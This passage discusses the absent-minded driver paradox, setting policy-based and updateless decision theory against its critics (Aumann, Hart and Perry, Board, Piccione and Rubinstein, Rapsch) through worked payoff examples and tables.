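Aumann and colleagues object that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver decides for an intersection where he isn't. This objection seems to apply more strongly to a policy-based driver. When he compares values of V(p), he varies what he does at both intersections, including one he may already have passed.

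Defenders of policy-based choice answer that the driver claims only that one computation produces his acts at both exits, not that his act at one exit causes what happens at the other. They differ from Aumann, Hart and Perry only about whether he should hold his choice at the other exit fixed while he evaluates his choice at this one.

If the driver uses a coin, leaving and continuing are equally good for him under the plan, so despite the disagreement, he loses nothing by following it, even by a causal theorist's standards.

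Without a coin, the driver who chooses a policy always continues and gets 1. By causal standards he gives something up, because leaving just this once would be worth 2 on average. His defenders point out that the same reasoning would make him leave at the first exit, so he would end up in the disastrous area every time. But a driver who leaves because of a momentary lapse, and would not have the same lapse at the other exit, would expect 2.

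The policy-based answer therefore assumes that both acts come from the same reasoning. This is natural for a driver who has the same information at both exits and no memory of passing the first, but the road and its payoffs don't guarantee it.

### News that arrives on the road

Perplexed also argued that recomputing the plan could go wrong in more complicated cases. Perplexed thought that if the driver learns something after planning and acts on it, he should make his later decisions by the test of action-optimality rather than by recalculating the plan.

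In the example Perplexed sketched, the driver first comes to a T-junction with a billboard showing the day's menu at his favourite restaurant, Casa de Maria. If the menu is chile, he will want to turn south towards Maria's. If it is enchiladas, which he dislikes, he will probably turn north and try for Marcello's Pizza. Either way, he then meets two identical intersections, and the sky is too cloudy for him to tell which way he is heading. Perplexed offered to work the example out and Dai said he would wait for it, but the exchange stopped there.

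Some simple payoffs are enough to test the claim.

| Menu and road | First exit | Second exit | Past both | Value of rule p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, south | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4p − 3p² |
| Enchiladas, south | 0 | 1 | 1 | p |
| Either menu, north | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2p − p² |

For every p between 0 and 1, south is better on chile days and north is better on enchilada days, so the driver should turn as Perplexed suggests. If the two menus are equally likely and he forgets which one he saw, the trip is worth

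½(4p − 3p²) + ½(2p − p²) = 3p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 3/4. He gets the same answer whether he does this calculation at home or at any of the four intersections. The test of action-optimality also gives 3/4. If he remembers the menu, his policy has a separate instruction for each one. He continues with probability 2/3 on chile days and always continues on enchilada days.

The news does no harm here because the policy already includes a response to it, and because what he would do on an enchilada day has no effect on what he earns on a chile day. Dai argued more generally that every planning-optimal rule is also action-optimal, so a driver who picks the action-optimal rule that matches his plan will always choose the plan. If that procedure is correct, so is recomputing the plan. Perplexed accepted this for problems with a single information set but doubted that it held for others.

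The theorem Dai relied on has limits. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the usual assumption that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first exit is worth 2 instead of 0, and the driver recognises the second exit but, at the first, still thinks he might be at the second. His best plan is to leave if he recognises the second exit and otherwise to continue, which always earns him 4. But at the first exit he gives each exit a probability of 1/2, so leaving seems to be worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and continuing only (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If he acts on these estimates, he leaves and gets 2 instead of 4.

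Recomputing the plan would have saved the driver. His beliefs are also partly to blame, since he could have noticed that he would recognise the second exit if he were there.

Perplexed's doubts have more force when there are other players. Dai agreed that UDT was mostly a theory for one player and that extending it to several looked very hard. Another participant explained that the difficulty arises because a UDT agent in effect hands her decision to someone at the planning stage. With several players there are several planners, and they can face a prisoner's dilemma with one another before anyone has acted.

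### A program the driver can erase

A policy-based driver also faces Piccione and Rubinstein's test, in which he can replace the program that computes the rational rule with one that continues with a fixed probability p* from then on.

Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the driver expects never to erase it. His credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, so he values erasing at

3/5 × (4p* − 3p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p*) = 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*².

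For every p* between 0 and 2/3, this is more than the 1.6 he expects if he carries out the answer of 2/3, and it reaches 1.8 at p* = 1/3. Yet Piccione and Rubinstein's intuition was that a rational driver should never want to erase the program. Only the time-consistent rule of 4/9 passes their test for every p*. They remark that it is easy to find another test that this rule fails. One such test is to offer the driver, while he is still in the bar, the chance to replace 4/9 with 2/3.

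With p* = 1/3, a driver who always erases the program gets only V(1/3) = 1, but he can also erase it some of the time. Let e be the probability that he erases the program each time he has the option. If he erases it at the first exit, the trip is worth 1. Otherwise he continues with probability 2/3 to the second exit, where he can expect 3 if he erases the program and 2 if he doesn't. The trip is therefore worth

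e + (1 − e) × 2/3 × (2 + e) = 4/3 + e/3 − 2e²/3.

| Probability of erasing, e | Value of the trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 |
| 1/4 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

The best policy is to erase with probability 1/4, so the driver at the intersection was right to think that erasing could help. Near e = 0, he gains 0.2 per visit for each unit of erasing probability. With 5/3 visits per trip, the gain per trip is 1/3, which is the slope of the formula at e = 0. His mistake was to assume that he could erase the program every time and still have the credence of someone who never does.

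Erasing helps because it acts as a memory. A program that he erases at the first exit is still gone at the second, and if he can still erase it, he knows he hasn't done so yet. This lets him follow different rules at the two exits. The gain is larger if he can choose both programs in advance. He does best with a first program that always continues, which he erases with probability 5/9 and replaces with one that continues with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of about 1.51.

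So the intuition behind the test is mistaken. The program found the best rule for a road without an erase option, but the driver's road has one. If he chooses policies, he will include that option in his calculation and sometimes use it. His standard in the bar and his standard on the road both favour some erasing, so the test doesn't show that they conflict.

### Is the model to blame?

Piccione and Rubinstein would instead conclude from this example that the usual model of the problem is ambiguous. A decision tree with information sets leaves open whether the driver plans before the trip, when he can reconsider, whether he can change his strategy more than once, and whether he can randomize. These details matter a great deal for the absent-minded driver, although they don't affect what is optimal for someone with perfect recall.

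Piccione and Rubinstein sorted their critics by how each had filled in the details. The symposium included papers by Aumann, Hart and Perry, by Gilboa, by Battigalli, and by Joseph Halpern, whose paper has the driver assume that he is reconsidering at the first intersection. Lipman described another approach.

| Proposal | Does he plan before the trip? | What he can change at an intersection | Rule |
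|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | Yes | The present act | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | The present act, as one of two agents | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | The present act, and acts at information sets his plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole strategy, at the first intersection only | 2/3 |
| Approach described by Lipman | Not specified | The present act and all later ones | 4/9 |

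The agreement on 2/3 is impressive, but the reasons for it differ, and Piccione and Rubinstein found some of them hard to accept. They suggested that if Halpern's driver wants to change the plan, he might infer that he is at the first intersection, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity. They asked why he shouldn't then also infer something when he doesn't want to change it.

Lipman denied that there is "one true way" to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees his situation. Ken Binmore thought the right way to proceed would remain mysterious until economists had satisfactory algorithmic models of the players. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with both.

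Dai's program for the trip is a modest step towards what Binmore wanted. It specifies when the driver's algorithm runs, what input it receives and what happens to its output. With these details fixed, UDT gives a single answer. But whoever writes the program must first answer Piccione and Rubinstein's questions. In Dai's version, the algorithm receives a random string and cannot replace itself. Adding a line that lets it replace itself gives the problem with the erase option, which has a different best policy. Choosing a policy therefore removes the conflict from any complete description of the trip, but doesn't determine which description fits the story.

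Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, argues that the story is coherent and that the usual way of formalising it is wrong. He drew the same distinction between the phenomenon and the model in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024). In his framework, a choice is a set of outcomes, and making it rules out every outcome outside the set. He proves that no path can then pass through the same information set twice, and calls this the Heraclitus property.

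No single set of outcomes can represent leaving at both of the driver's exits. Before the first exit, the disastrous area, home and the motel are all still possible. Leaving there must rule out everything except the disastrous area, so "leave" has to be the set that contains only that outcome. At the second exit, the disastrous area is no longer possible, so choosing the same set would rule out every remaining outcome.

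Rapsch therefore uses Gilboa's version of the story, in which chance decides which of two agents gets the first exit. For each agent, leaving leads to the disastrous area if he was assigned the first exit and home if he was assigned the second. These two outcomes form a well-defined set because they belong to different scenarios. Each agent also has a private random signal in place of a coin. Rapsch proves that the result is a consistent game with perfect recall. On his view, the paradoxical conclusions come from how the problem is modeled, not from absent-mindedness itself.

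Rapsch's result gives good reason to think that the driver's situation involves no contradiction. It is less helpful for deciding how one person should regard his own decision at the other exit, because the two agents never face that question. Piccione and Rubinstein had already made this complaint about Gilboa. A policy-based driver can keep the original tree, since he uses it only to work out the probabilities of the three endings, and these are well defined even though his path crosses the same information set twice.

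### How far the road tests updatelessness

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once and judges that policy without updating on observations. The driver's problem is a good test of the first feature but only a weak test of the second.

The driver reaches an intersection under every policy and however his coin lands, so arriving there rules out none of the three endings. Even in Milano and Perea's model, he learns only that he has not already left at the first exit, and he may still be about to leave there. An evidential halfer takes account of his arrival and still maximises V(p), as an updateless driver does.

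For a stronger test, the driver would have to learn that some history had not occurred, and his policy would have to affect what he earned in that history. Suppose the highway is closed on half of all nights. On those nights he stays at the bar, and the owner, who knows his rule, gives him a room worth 2p to him. Before he finds out whether the road is open, a rule is worth

½(4p − 3p²) + ½(2p) = 3p − 1.5p²,

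which is highest at p = 1, where it is 1.5. A driver who has reached an intersection knows that the road is open. If he disregards the closed nights he continues with probability 2/3, and over all nights he averages 1.33. An updateless driver always continues. On open nights he knowingly accepts 1 when he could have expected 1.33, because the same policy gets him a better room on nights when he never sets out. Someone who thinks this unreasonable can still choose policies on the original road, where no such sacrifice arises.
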